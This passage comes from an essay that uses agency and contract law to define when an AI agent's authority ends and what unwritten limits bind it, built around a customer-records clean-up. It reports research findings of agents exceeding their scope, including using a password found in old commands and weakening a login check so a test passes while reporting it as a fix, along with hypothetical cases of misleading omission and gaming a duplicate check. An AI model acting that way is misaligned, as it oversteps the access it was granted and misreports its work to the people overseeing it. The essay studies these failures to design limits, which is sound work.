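- **Circumstances change.** If a neighbour strikes oil, the broker should realise that the owner wouldn't want to sell for $50,000 any more.

The third edition, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), keeps the last ground in section 3.09. Authority ends when the legal agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer assent, so a broker who carelessly missed the news about the oil has no excuse. Under section 3.10, the principal can also revoke the authority by telling the legal agent, even if they had agreed otherwise, and the revocation takes effect once the legal agent has notice of it. Chest of Books' *By Terms Of Original Agreement* explains that a principal can usually revoke authority even without a right to do so. The owner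 might owe the broker money for breaking a promise, but the broker still has to stop.

Under the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010), an agency also ends when its subject no longer exists, as when a house burns down before the broker sells it.

Each of these grounds has a counterpart for an AI agent:

| How authority ends | Stopping condition for an AI agent | Example in the customer records |
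|---|---|---|
| Somebody completes the act | A check before each stage that the work still needs doing | A clerk has already merged the duplicates by hand |
| A stated time passes | A deadline that the software enforces | The firm allows the agent until 6 p.m. on Friday |
| A reasonable time passes | A default expiry date on every job | The job closes after 30 days unless someone renews it |
| A stated event occurs | A signal from outside the run | The firm starts moving to the new system |
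| Circumstances change | A pause and a question to the firm | A customer sues, and the firm may need the old records as evidence |
| The principal revokes | A stop command that the software checks for between actions | A manager presses "stop" |

The firm's instruction already contains a stated event, the move to the new system. The AI agent's permission to change the old database should end when the move begins. After that, a merge in the old database might never reach the new one, which would leave the firm with two conflicting versions of its customer list.

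Ordinary software can enforce most of these conditions without relying on the AI agent's judgment. Changed circumstances are the exception, because somebody has to notice the lawsuit and see why it matters. The AI agent can pause and ask even if it isn't sure that its permission has ended, and asking does the firm very little harm if the answer is to carry on.

The law lets open-ended authority last for a "reasonable time", a default that suits AI agents badly. The term is vague, and USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency* quotes a presumption that an agency continues until enough time has passed to make its continuation implausible. A broker who has heard nothing from a client for two years will probably phone before selling the client's field, but an AI agent with a forgotten permission may just run again. An AI agent's permission should therefore expire unless somebody renews it.

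Lawmakers can overlook expiry too. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Termination of Agencies* criticised a statute that listed death, disability, bankruptcy and revocation but left out the passage of time and the completion of the work. Software that has a cancel button but no expiry date has the same gap.

### The French duty to finish

In French law, a mandate is a contract that gives one person, the mandatary, power to act for another. Article 1989 of the Civil Code forbids the mandatary to go beyond the mandate. For example, power to settle a dispute doesn't include power to send it to arbitration.

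Article 1991 requires the mandatary to carry out the mandate for as long as it lasts, and to pay damages if he doesn't. If the principal dies, the mandatary must still finish business already begun when delay would be dangerous. For example, if a merchant dies while his mandatary is unloading his fruit from a ship, the mandatary must finish unloading it, because the fruit could rot while the heirs settle the estate.

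Under this duty, a performer may have to keep working after its authority ends. An AI agent could likewise do more damage by abandoning a half-finished change than by completing it.

### A scope and a timer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and includes a rule much like a limited grant of authority. Before an AI agent acts on its own, it and the user need a shared "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent), and when it must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with a plan that includes a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to complete the bookings.

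OpenAI wants software to keep the scope in a record that it can check and enforce. The suggested fields would look like this for the customer records:

- **Allowed tools:** the customer database and the matching program.
- **Latest time:** Friday, 6 p.m.
- **Maximum cost:** $200.
- **Constraints on tools:** merge records, but never delete one without a backup.
- **Additional details:** stop if the move to the new system begins.

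Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the AI agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI allows no exceptions to the scope, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent hands work to other AI agents, those agents must keep to the same scope and obey any request to stop.

The timer replaces the law's "reasonable time" with a definite one, which is clearly better for work that nobody is watching. But a model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, and it lists respect for scopes of autonomy among the skills on which trust will increasingly depend. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the timer as well.

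### Contracts that the software enforces

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, designed a formal contract for this purpose. They write it as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

The seven parts are the inputs, the required output, the skills and tools the AI agent may use, the resources it may consume, the time allowed, the success criteria and the conditions that end the contract. Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ. The agent fulfils the contract when

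Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ,

where 1[φᵢ] is one if the work meets the criterion and zero if it doesn't, and θ is a threshold set in advance. The contract ends regardless of success if the agent uses up any one of its resources, runs out of time, hits an error it can't recover from or receives a cancellation.

A contract can end in one of four states: "fulfilled", "violated" (the agent breached a limit before it succeeded), "expired" (time ran out) or "terminated" (somebody cancelled). This is much better than a single "finished" status. But a contract has no separate condition for changed circumstances, so if the customer sues, the run continues until somebody cancels it or it reaches another limit.

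Ye and Tan tested the contracts in four experiments with two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one AI agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and received updates on how much remained. Without a contract, they had six rounds and no token limit.

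The contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461 and reduced its variance by a factor of 525. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The lower cap on rounds and the reminders about the budget probably explain the savings better than the token limit does, because the average run used only 7% of that limit.

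The second experiment divided a budget among three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. The software checked every allocation, so it never allocated more than the total. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. The software counts a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so one long call can exceed the limit. Quality scores varied much less with contracts, mostly because one run without them failed badly.

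In the third, agents wrote urgent messages for 24 crises. Agents with a quality threshold and a cap on revisions used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without these limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, so a limit can sometimes help an agent finish.

In the last experiment, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three time limits, with more reasoning allowed under the longer ones. It solved 70% with 30 seconds, 76% with 60 and 86% with 90. At 30 seconds, 13 of the 50 runs timed out, and these timeouts probably account for most of the 15 failures.

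Ye and Tan open with a more dramatic case, in which two AI agents asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The figure is doubtful. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company promoting a product to prevent such failures, and the weekly costs it lists add up to only $25,658. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* gives the same weekly costs and reports that the story appeared on Medium before Tech Startups, the outlet Ye and Tan cite, picked it up. Hou and colleagues found similar unbounded loops in published code, so this kind of failure is real, but the bill is weak evidence of how much one costs.

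### Stopped, but not finished

A $50 cap would have ended that loop early, but the agents' research would still have been unfinished. For the customer records, "expired" could describe a database with 200 doubtful pairs left or one that the AI agent had barely touched. The software should therefore record why the run ended separately from the condition of the work, which a verifier or a person at the firm still has to assess.

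A sudden stop can also make the records worse. To merge Jon Smith with Jonathan Smith, the AI agent copies any missing details into one record, moves the other record's orders to it and deletes the duplicate. If the timer stops the agent after the second step, the firm has a duplicate record with no orders. If the agent deleted the duplicate before moving its orders, a stop between those steps could leave orders linked to a record that no longer exists. Databases can prevent this by grouping the steps into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction in the firm's database can't undo a change to a mailing list that another company runs.

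OpenAI tells its models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before they do anything irreversible. They should back up the data, try the action in a dry run where possible, and document what they have done and how to reverse it.

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about instead of stopping halfway through. Claude should likewise raise its concerns before it starts a task, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting. In the customer records task, the AI agent can often foresee a problem before it starts. If a batch of 1,000 records takes ten minutes, all 50 batches will take more than eight hours. With a six-hour timer, the agent can finish at most 36, so before the first merge it should ask for more time or agree with the firm on which customers to do first.

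Some problems, such as a lawsuit, may appear only after the work has begun. The surgeon comparison is less useful in those cases, but an AI agent has an advantage over a surgeon because it can work in batches, which give it a safe place to stop every few minutes.

### Keeping something back for the end

If the timer runs out in the middle of a dangerous change, the French rule suggests finishing the change, and OpenAI's rule forbids finishing it. OpenAI's rule is safer for AI agents. A French mandatary may have to carry on because a dead principal can't give new instructions, and a court can later make the mandatary pay for mistakes. An AI agent can usually reach the firm, and it can't pay for its mistakes. An agent that could extend its own time whenever it judged delay dangerous might also keep finding reasons to continue. Lee and colleagues found that agents told to persist broke more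 rules.

The firm can get most of the benefit of the French rule by including the closing work in the original permission. Suppose the budget is B, the next batch could cost up to m, and closing down costs s. After spending x, the agent should start another batch only if

x + m + s ≤ B.

If an agent has a budget of $200, a batch could cost $8 and closing costs $12, the agent can start its last batch only if it has spent no more than $180. The same calculation works for time. If batches take up to ten minutes and closing takes 15, an agent with six hours shouldn't start a batch after five hours and 35 minutes. The allowance for a batch should be generous, because one of Ye and Tan's agents exceeded its limit by 40%.

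A stop command needs a stricter rule under which the AI agent makes no more changes and the database software cancels any incomplete transaction. The manager may have pressed "stop" because the merges are wrong, in which case finishing the batch would add to the damage. The rule also gives the agent no grounds to argue that it needs a few more minutes. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine an appropriate person's instruction to stop an action, even if Claude is confident that continuing is right.

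Sometimes nobody tells an agent to stop because nobody knows it is still working. Under Anthropic's guidance, if people seem unaware that a process is continuing, Claude may bring it to an orderly close or at least seek someone's attention before continuing. For example, two agents that have been asking each other for clarification for more than two days would have good reason to do so.

When the AI agent reaches the planned end of its time or budget, an orderly stop for the customer records would require these steps:

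1. The agent starts no new batch and cancels any searches it has scheduled or given to other AI agents.
2. It finishes the current merge if the reserve allows, and otherwise reverses it.
3. Ordinary software checks that every order still belongs to an existing customer and that the total number of orders hasn't changed.
4. The agent records where it stopped, which matching rule it was using, what remains and why the run ended.
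5. It sends this to someone who can renew the job.
6. The software withdraws its access to the database and the email tool.

Under section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the end of a legal agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders reasonably believe that the legal agent may still act. A principal who dismisses a broker should therefore tell the buyers, a last step that people often neglect. Similarly, an AI agent's password can keep working after its job has closed, and other programs will go on accepting the agent's changes.

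A manager should renew the timer only after deciding that the job should continue. One who has to renew it every 20 minutes will soon do so without thinking, like the clerk with 600 approvals. OpenAI sees the same risk in scopes that are too narrow. Setting the timer somewhat longer than the job is expected to take avoids most of this problem. When the timer runs out, the agent should tell the manager how many records remain and what they will cost. If the manager doesn't reply, the job should stay closed.

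The reserve is only for closing the job. If the agent finishes closing with ten minutes left, it shouldn't use them to email customers about the doubtful pairs, even if the email tool still works.

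## Implied limits on what a performer may do along the way

The firm's instruction doesn't forbid those emails, so an AI agent that looked only for a written ban would send them. Contracts also leave limits unstated, and English judges have been refining their tests for implied terms since the nineteenth century.

### What English courts will add to a contract

In *The Moorcock* (1889), the owners of a ship of that name had arranged to unload it at a jetty on the Thames. Both sides knew that the ship would rest on the riverbed at low tide. When the tide went out, the ship settled on a ridge that damaged its hull. The contract didn't mention the riverbed, but the Court of Appeal held the jetty's owners liable because they hadn't taken reasonable care to find out whether the berth was safe. isurv's *The Moorcock* quotes the court's reasoning that the law adds what "must obviously have been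 the intention of the parties" to make the transaction work, a test lawyers call business efficacy.

*Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939) supplied another test for implied terms. A company had hired Shirlaw as managing director for ten years, and new owners removed him early. Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an "officious bystander" interrupting the original negotiation to suggest a term. If both sides would have snapped "Oh, of course!", the term was part of the contract.

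In *BP Refinery v Shire of Hastings* (1977), a dispute over local taxes on an Australian oil refinery, Lord Simon combined these tests with some others. An implied term must:

1. be reasonable and fair
2. be necessary to make the contract work
3. be so obvious that it goes without saying
4. be capable of clear expression
5. not contradict anything the contract states.

The leading modern decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). Marks and Spencer, a retailer, had paid rent on a London office up to 24 March 2012. Its lease ended on 24 January, under a clause that let it leave early if it paid a further £919,800 plus tax. It asked for two months' rent back, although the lease didn't provide for a refund. The court unanimously refused, because the lease worked without a refund and the law had long let landlords keep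 rent paid in advance. It wasn't enough that a refund seemed fair, or even that the parties would have agreed to one if somebody had suggested it.

Lord Neuberger also adjusted Lord Simon's list. The case note *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company* quotes his view that a term can qualify if it is either necessary or obvious, although it will usually be both. A term is necessary if the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without it, so absolute necessity isn't required. The people who answer the bystander are imaginary reasonable people in the parties' position, not the parties themselves.

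Simmons & Simmons' *Return of the officious bystander* (2016) describes the decision as a return to a tougher test, and later results have been tough. Barton had lost £1.2 million in deposits and expenses while trying to buy a London property. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Barton and others v Morris and another* (2023), the owner agreed to pay him that sum if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million. The buyer he introduced paid less. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2023) reports that the court split three to two and awarded him nothing. According to No5's *Silence can be dangerous* (2023), Lady Rose refused to imply a term for a reasonable fee because it would have contradicted the agreed terms, the contract worked without it, and the two sides wouldn't obviously have accepted it.

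The most useful point for an AI agent is Lord Neuberger's warning to word the bystander's question with great care. If the bystander asks the firm, "Do you want correct addresses?", the firm will say "Of course", but if he asks, "May this program write to 6,000 of your customers about the state of your database?", it will want to think about it. The agent should ask itself the second question, because it describes the action and the people it affects.

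### Reasonable terms and good faith

American courts have more room to fill gaps than English courts. Under section 204 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, if the parties have left out a term that is essential to their rights and duties, the court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances. Under the official comments, the court should preferably apply community standards of fairness rather than guess what the parties would have negotiated. English law narrows the difference with default rules for every contract of a certain type. *Belize It or Not* (2016) distinguishes these rules from terms implied into one particular contract.

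The two systems differ more over good faith. Under section 205 of the Restatement, every contract imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing on each party. The comments' examples of bad faith include slacking off, deliberately doing imperfect work and evading the spirit of the bargain. An AI agent that blanks customers' second email addresses to pass a test for duplicates is evading the spirit of the bargain. English law has no general duty of good faith and deals with particular kinds of unfairness through separate rules, although some judges have found such a duty in long-term contracts that depend on cooperation.

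Canadian law was closer to English law until the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company called Can-Am under a contract that renewed every three years unless one side gave six months' notice. Hrynew, a rival dealer, wanted to merge their businesses. Can-Am told a regulator, but not Bhasin, that it planned to have Bhasin work for Hrynew's agency. It also appointed Hrynew to audit Bhasin's records and falsely told Bhasin that Hrynew had to keep them confidential. When Bhasin refused the audit, Can-Am gave notice, and most of his sales staff went to Hrynew. Bhasin won $87,000, the value of the business he had lost.

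In the same Supreme Court of Canada judgment, Justice Cromwell thought that the old approach was out of step with the law in most American states and with what business people expect. He recognised a duty in every contract not to lie to the other side or knowingly mislead it about matters directly linked to performance. The duty doesn't require either side to volunteer information or put the other's interests first. Cromwell also warned judges not to use good faith as an excuse for "palm tree" justice, meaning decisions based on their own moral reactions to a case.

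A party can break this duty even while following the contract's procedures. In *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), a property group knowingly misled its winter maintenance contractor into believing that their contract would continue, then ended it with the required ten days' notice. The Supreme Court of Canada found the group in breach.

An AI agent could similarly mislead the firm without writing anything false in its final report. Suppose it announces on Monday that it will compare phone numbers, then drops the comparison because it is slow. If Friday's report lists the merges and doesn't mention phone numbers, the firm will still believe the agent compared them, so the agent should disclose that it dropped the comparison.

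Honesty alone is too low a standard for an AI agent, though. Contract law lets companies withhold some information because each is entitled to pursue its own profit. An AI agent has no business of its own to protect, so it has no similar reason to withhold what the firm would want to know. Agency law is a better model here because it also requires loyalty.

### What a legal agent may do

A party to a contract may generally do anything that neither the contract nor the general law forbids, but a legal agent may do on the principal's behalf only what the principal has authorised. For the 6,000 emails, the AI agent should therefore check whether it has permission to act, rather than whether anything forbids it.

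A performer doesn't need explicit permission for every step. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the legal agent reasonably understands them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the courier. If the limit is $100 and the document must arrive by 10 a.m., paying $95 for a courier that seems more reliable than a $75 one is probably fine. Someone who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50. In the customer records, treating "St." and "Street" as the same word while searching for duplicates is incidental to the job, and a sensible firm wouldn't want to be asked about it.

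The official comments to section 2.02 identify acts for which a legal agent should assume it needs specific permission. These acts include crimes, gifts of the principal's property, and acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal ordered. Writing to 6,000 people about their personal data could well fall into the last group.

Section 8.09 also requires a legal agent to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions, even those the legal agent thinks are foolish. So an AI agent told to keep the older customer number should keep it even if it prefers the newer one.

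Section 8.01 requires loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user set a limit of $500 and may never learn of the cheaper offer. In the customer records example, an agent would be similarly disloyal if it spent $100 on an address-checking service sold by its supplier when the firm already pays for one that is just as good. An agent can also be disloyal for nobler reasons, as in another of Riedl and Desai's examples, where it pays more for a record player because the seller has promised to fight animal cruelty.

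Riedl and Desai mainly argue that implied authority serves the same purpose in law as value alignment does in computer science. Value alignment means making an AI system act according to human values, which is supposed to rule out harmful behavior that an incomplete instruction doesn't mention. Developers have mostly trained language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai want them to also train models to be loyal to the principal and to disclose the principal's identity to outsiders who deal with the AI agent.

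The comparison is useful, but implied authority depends much more on the particular principal and task. Even a kind and honest program might email the customers, because the emails are neither cruel nor false. The program also needs information about how this firm treats its customers and what the firm wanted from the clean-up.

Riedl and Desai expect alignment training to make overtly harmful plans increasingly unlikely, and they expect credit limits, logins and refunds to catch many other mistakes. This is plausible for online shopping, where a bank can often reverse a payment, but a lost customer database can't be restored that way.

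A later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), proposes treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, instead of applying rules made for people directly to software. That seems right, since an AI agent can't pay the $50.

### Work nobody asked for

A performer who does unrequested work usually earns nothing for it, even if it helps. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man had paid a premium that kept a life insurance policy in force, and he wanted to be repaid from the proceeds before a lender. The English Court of Appeal refused, and Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs."

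An AI agent doesn't usually charge for extra work, but the firm still has to deal with the results. Suppose the agent is cleaning the customer records and corrects product names that look misspelled. Somebody now has to check the changes, and one of the names may be a brand name that is intentionally spelled that way. The agent should have mentioned the names in its report without changing them.

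The law makes an exception for emergencies. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station and nobody collected it. The railway company paid to stable it, and the court made the owner repay the company. But the exception is narrow. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm sold furs it was holding for a customer in German-occupied Romania, whom it couldn't reach. The firm lost because it could have put the furs in cold storage and hadn't acted in good faith. So a performer who can't reach the principal also needs a real emergency, and must do no more than the emergency requires.

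### Five limits on the clean-up

These rules suggest five limits that an AI agent could apply to any open-ended task:

- Use only lawful means.
- Keep each action in proportion to the task.
- Respect the interests of people outside the firm.
- Don't widen your own access.
- Ask before taking an irreversible step.

**Lawful means.** A person who breaks the law for an employer risks a fine or prison. An AI agent doesn't, so one that was merely loyal could be very willing to break the law for its principal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) therefore argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when a principal orders them.

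When the AI agent merges the customer records, it may find that one of Jon Smith's two records shows he agreed to marketing and the other shows he later withdrew his consent. If the merged record shows only that he agreed, the firm may send him unlawful advertising. The agent should keep the withdrawal and list such cases. Where the law is unclear, for example on how long the firm must keep an old invoice, the agent should leave the record alone and report the question.

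**Proportion.** OpenAI's Model Spec also says that, to limit side effects, each action should be proportionate to the objective and narrowly tailored to it. Models should also avoid bad surprises, which it defines as unexpected, lasting harm from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. The AI agent could finish its search sooner by locking the customer database for three hours on Monday morning, but the sales staff couldn't take orders during that time, so it should run the search at night.

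**People outside the firm.** The 6,000 emails fail this test unless the firm approves them, and any approved emails should identify the sender. The AI agent could also disclose personal data to a stranger less visibly, by pasting customers' names and addresses into a free online postcode checker. OpenAI lists web requests that contain sensitive user data among the side effects that its models should control.

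**Access.** Suppose a clerk typed the password for the payments system into a customer's notes. The password still works, and the card details in that system would settle most of the 200 doubtful pairs. The AI agent shouldn't use it, even for the clean-up, because the firm decided which systems the agent could use, and a clerk's carelessness doesn't change that decision. The agent should report where the password is, without repeating it. OpenAI treats expanding permissions as a side effect, and it forbids its models to pursue credentials or other resources as a goal of their own.

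**Irreversible steps.** In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. OpenAI prefers that the model offer to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and archive the messages instead of deleting them. This is arguably overcautious, since the user asked for deletion. The case for asking is much stronger with the customer records, because "clean up" doesn't clearly mean deleting any of them. The AI agent should ask a single question about all the customers who last bought something in 2009, or archive their records.

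### When two limits conflict

At 5:40 p.m., the AI agent discovers that an old fault has linked 300 customers to the wrong addresses. At 6 p.m., the firm's mailing program will send out their account statements, and strangers will open them. Respect for the customers is a reason to stop the mailing, but the agent can do so only by logging in with an administrator's password it found in the notes, which would widen its own access. It messages three people at the firm, and nobody answers.

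An employer would probably thank a human employee who used the password. Under the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a legal agent who meets an unforeseen emergency and can't reach the principal may do what reasonably seems necessary to prevent a substantial loss. OpenAI does not allow its models this exception.

The AI agent should look for a step it is already allowed to take. It has permission to edit customer records, so it could set those 300 to "do not mail" and note the old settings so that somebody can restore them. This is well within the purpose of the clean-up and protects the customers without a new login.

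If the records have no such setting, the agent should keep trying to reach someone and let the mailing go ahead. This does real harm, and the rule would be much harder to defend if lives were at stake instead of bank balances. But an AI agent with general permission to use stray passwords in emergencies would also use them when it had misread the data and there was no emergency. The firm can avoid most of the dilemma if, before the work starts, it gives the agent a button that only pauses the mailing program.

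### Whether "reasonable" is too vague

Several of these limits depend on what a reasonable performer would understand, and a critic could say that this gives an AI agent no guidance. Even judges disagree about what a reasonable performer would understand. Marks and Spencer won its refund in the High Court before losing it on appeal, and Barton lost by a single vote.

However, those disputes reached the country's highest court because they were hard. Whether the AI agent may use the payments password is an easy question. For harder questions, an AI agent that can think of several sensible readings of its instruction should hesitate to pick one, at least if the choice matters. An English court showed similar caution in *Trollope and Colls v North West Metropolitan Regional Hospital Board* (1973), when it refused to add a term to a building contract because at least four different terms would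 have filled the gap.

Whether the choice matters is partly a question of cost. Let p be the chance that the firm would object to an action, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking. If asking would prevent the loss, the agent should ask when

pL > c.

Suppose asking the firm a question takes $2 of a clerk's time, and sending unwanted emails to 6,000 customers would cost the firm $3,000 in complaints and lost business. The agent should ask before sending them if there is more than one chance in 1,500 that the firm would object. It doesn't need a precise definition of "reasonable" to see that the chance is higher than that. Writing "Street" in full might have a 10% chance of drawing an objection, but if changing it back costs $1, the expected loss is ten cents. That is less than the $2 cost of asking, so the agent should just choose. This calculation shouldn't override the ban on unlawful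 means or on widening access, since an agent could make either look acceptable by underestimating the chance of an objection.

The vagueness does more damage when the AI agent doesn't realise there is anything to ask about. If it is certain the fax column is obsolete, it will set p to zero and clear the column, including the delivery codes. For risks the firm can foresee, it can replace the standard with a fixed rule, such as having the email tool block any message to more than ten customers until a manager approves it. That rule would delay some harmless messages, but it would work even if the agent had no idea why the firm might object.

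## Can an AI agent infer the end point and limits nobody wrote down?

A block on mass emails prevents only a mistake the firm foresaw. The AI agent has to work out for itself which other actions would be mistakes. It can't tell whether a job substantially serves its purpose, or what the firm would obviously have agreed to, without inferring what the firm wants. People who prefer strict written terms expect it to guess wrong too often.

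To respect an unwritten limit, an agent must notice that the instruction leaves something open, work out what the firm would want, and keep to that answer while it works. Some researchers have tested how well models infer such limits when asked about them, and others have counted how often agents stay within them unprompted.

### Guessing a hidden clause

Judges have no answer key for a gap in a contract, because the parties never wrote the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, made one by taking real contracts and hiding a clause that the parties had negotiated. They then described a dispute that the clause would settle and asked readers how it should come out. They used three contracts from American court files behind a paywall, which models were unlikely to have seen in training:

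- A rapper cancels a concert after slipping and falling. Under the hidden clause, the agency that booked him still earns its full commission, unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hires a law firm for a share of any payout. The next day the employer offers him $60,000, and he accepts without consulting the firm. Under the hidden clause, he owes the firm its full percentage.
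- A tea company tells its supplier that it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. Under the hidden clause, the supplier can charge for stock it held because of a forecast, even without an order.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. They chose from four answers. Arbel and Hoffman also gave the models two altered versions of the test, one with only the contract's title and one with a contract rewritten to favor the other side.

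| Readers | What they read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 25% |
| Members of the public | The contract without the clause | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | The contract without the clause | 59% |
| Language models | The contract without the clause | 88% |
| Language models | Only the contract's title | 68% |
| Language models | A contract rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |

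Law students did only slightly better than the public, and the lawyers' lead over both groups was not statistically significant. The models ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The bottle contract was the hardest for the models, which did no better on it than the public. The lawyers did worse than the public. Most lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company owed money only for signed orders. That is a sensible guess and probably the usual arrangement, but these two companies had agreed on something else.

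Readers who got the main question right also answered a second one about the clause's details, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people and 6.25% for guessing. But in the 84 runs where a model correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, it never chose the right price, and in 81 of them it chose the price listed in the contract's first section. An AI agent could make a similar mistake with the customer records if it realised that the firm must keep old invoices but took the number of years from the wrong document.

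### Usual terms and unusual ones

The models scored 68% without the contract, so they probably relied heavily on what such deals normally contain. On the law firm and bottle contracts, they were as accurate with the title as with the full text. On the rapper's contract, their accuracy fell to just above chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

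The request "Clean up our customer records before we move to the new system" names a task but doesn't spell out its end point or limits. An AI agent can make up for this by reading other material, such as the new system's manual or the notes from the last clean-up, but it would have to know what to look for.

Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all of them filed with the American securities regulator in 2025 and 2026. The six models chose the right answer 87% of the time. They did best on standard documents, such as promissory notes (98%), and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate, such as promises to cover each other's losses (61%). Two of the models had finished training before 112 of these contracts were filed and did just as well on those, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

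The models were right on 93.6% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal rule and 59.8% of those that went against it. A model sorted the clauses, and experts might classify some differently, but the 59.8% is close to the 60% for the rewritten contracts. It is also far higher than a reader would score by always choosing the usual rule, so the models were getting some information from the text.

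So the agent working on the customer records will probably guess an ordinary limit, such as making a backup before any deletion, because most firms want one. It is much less likely to guess that this firm's warehouse keeps delivery codes in the fax column.

Asking several models can help identify doubtful cases. All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them. They disagreed on the other 30. An AI agent that put such questions to six models and asked the firm whenever they disagreed would ask about a quarter of the time and miss very few errors. But the errors it missed would probably be the fax-column kind, since all five contracts that every model got wrong reversed a usual rule.

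These tests also gave the models more help than an AI agent gets, because someone had already found the gap, described the dispute and listed four possible answers. In another test, on 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked models to write the missing clause. Another model graded the results. The models succeeded 53% of the time when given only the description of the dispute and 61% when also given the contract, a gain of only 7.3 percentage points before rounding.

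### The critics' case

Arbel and Hoffman argued in an earlier article that language models could help courts interpret contracts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein replied that no experiment could show whether such a method works, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Hiding a clause answers this objection well where the parties did agree on a term, but we learn much less from it about gaps they left because they disagreed or wanted someone else to decide later.

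A firm can have gaps of that kind too. The sales department may want to keep every customer from 2009 while the finance department wants to remove them. If nobody has settled the matter, there is no answer for the AI agent to infer, and it should ask someone with the authority to choose.

Jonathan Choi objects that models' legal judgments change with the wording of the question and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Choi's results for an older model, GPT-4.1. Rewording the question changed the verdict at most 3% of the time in two of the five disputes, but between 28% and 52% of the time in two others. Choi took all five from hard appeal cases, so this instability may be worst where the answer is least clear.

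Brandon Waldon and colleagues add that users can word a question to get the answer they already favor. Arbel and Hoffman want each side in a lawsuit to disclose its question so that the other can try a different one. The problem is bigger for an AI agent than for a court, because the agent writes its own question and has no opponent to object if it asks about correct addresses instead of 6,000 emails. Software could reduce this risk by writing the question for the agent in a fixed form.

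The most serious remaining doubt is whether clauses hidden for a test resemble terms that nobody wrote down. People write some terms down because they are unusual, which would make real gaps easier to fill than these artificial ones. But the rest of a document can also contain clues to a hidden clause, which would make the artificial gaps easier. The rapper's contract, for example, stated in another section that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that they don't know which effect is larger.

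### When nobody asks the question

Qu and colleagues tested agents that had to find the limits while doing a job. Each of their 500 scenarios combines a harmless request with an opportunity to go too far. In about 7,500 trials using four coding products and six models, the agents usually stayed within limits, going out of scope in 10.8% of runs on average.

The failures can be serious. In one run, an agent asked to put a service on a test server searched a record of old commands, found a database password and used it. In another, a user wanted a failing test of an administrator's page to pass. The agent changed the login check to let everyone in and reported this as a fix.

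When the researchers removed the statement of what the user had agreed to, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running a Chinese model, GLM-4.6, on a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. Qu and colleagues conclude that a written statement lets an agent match text instead of inferring the boundary.

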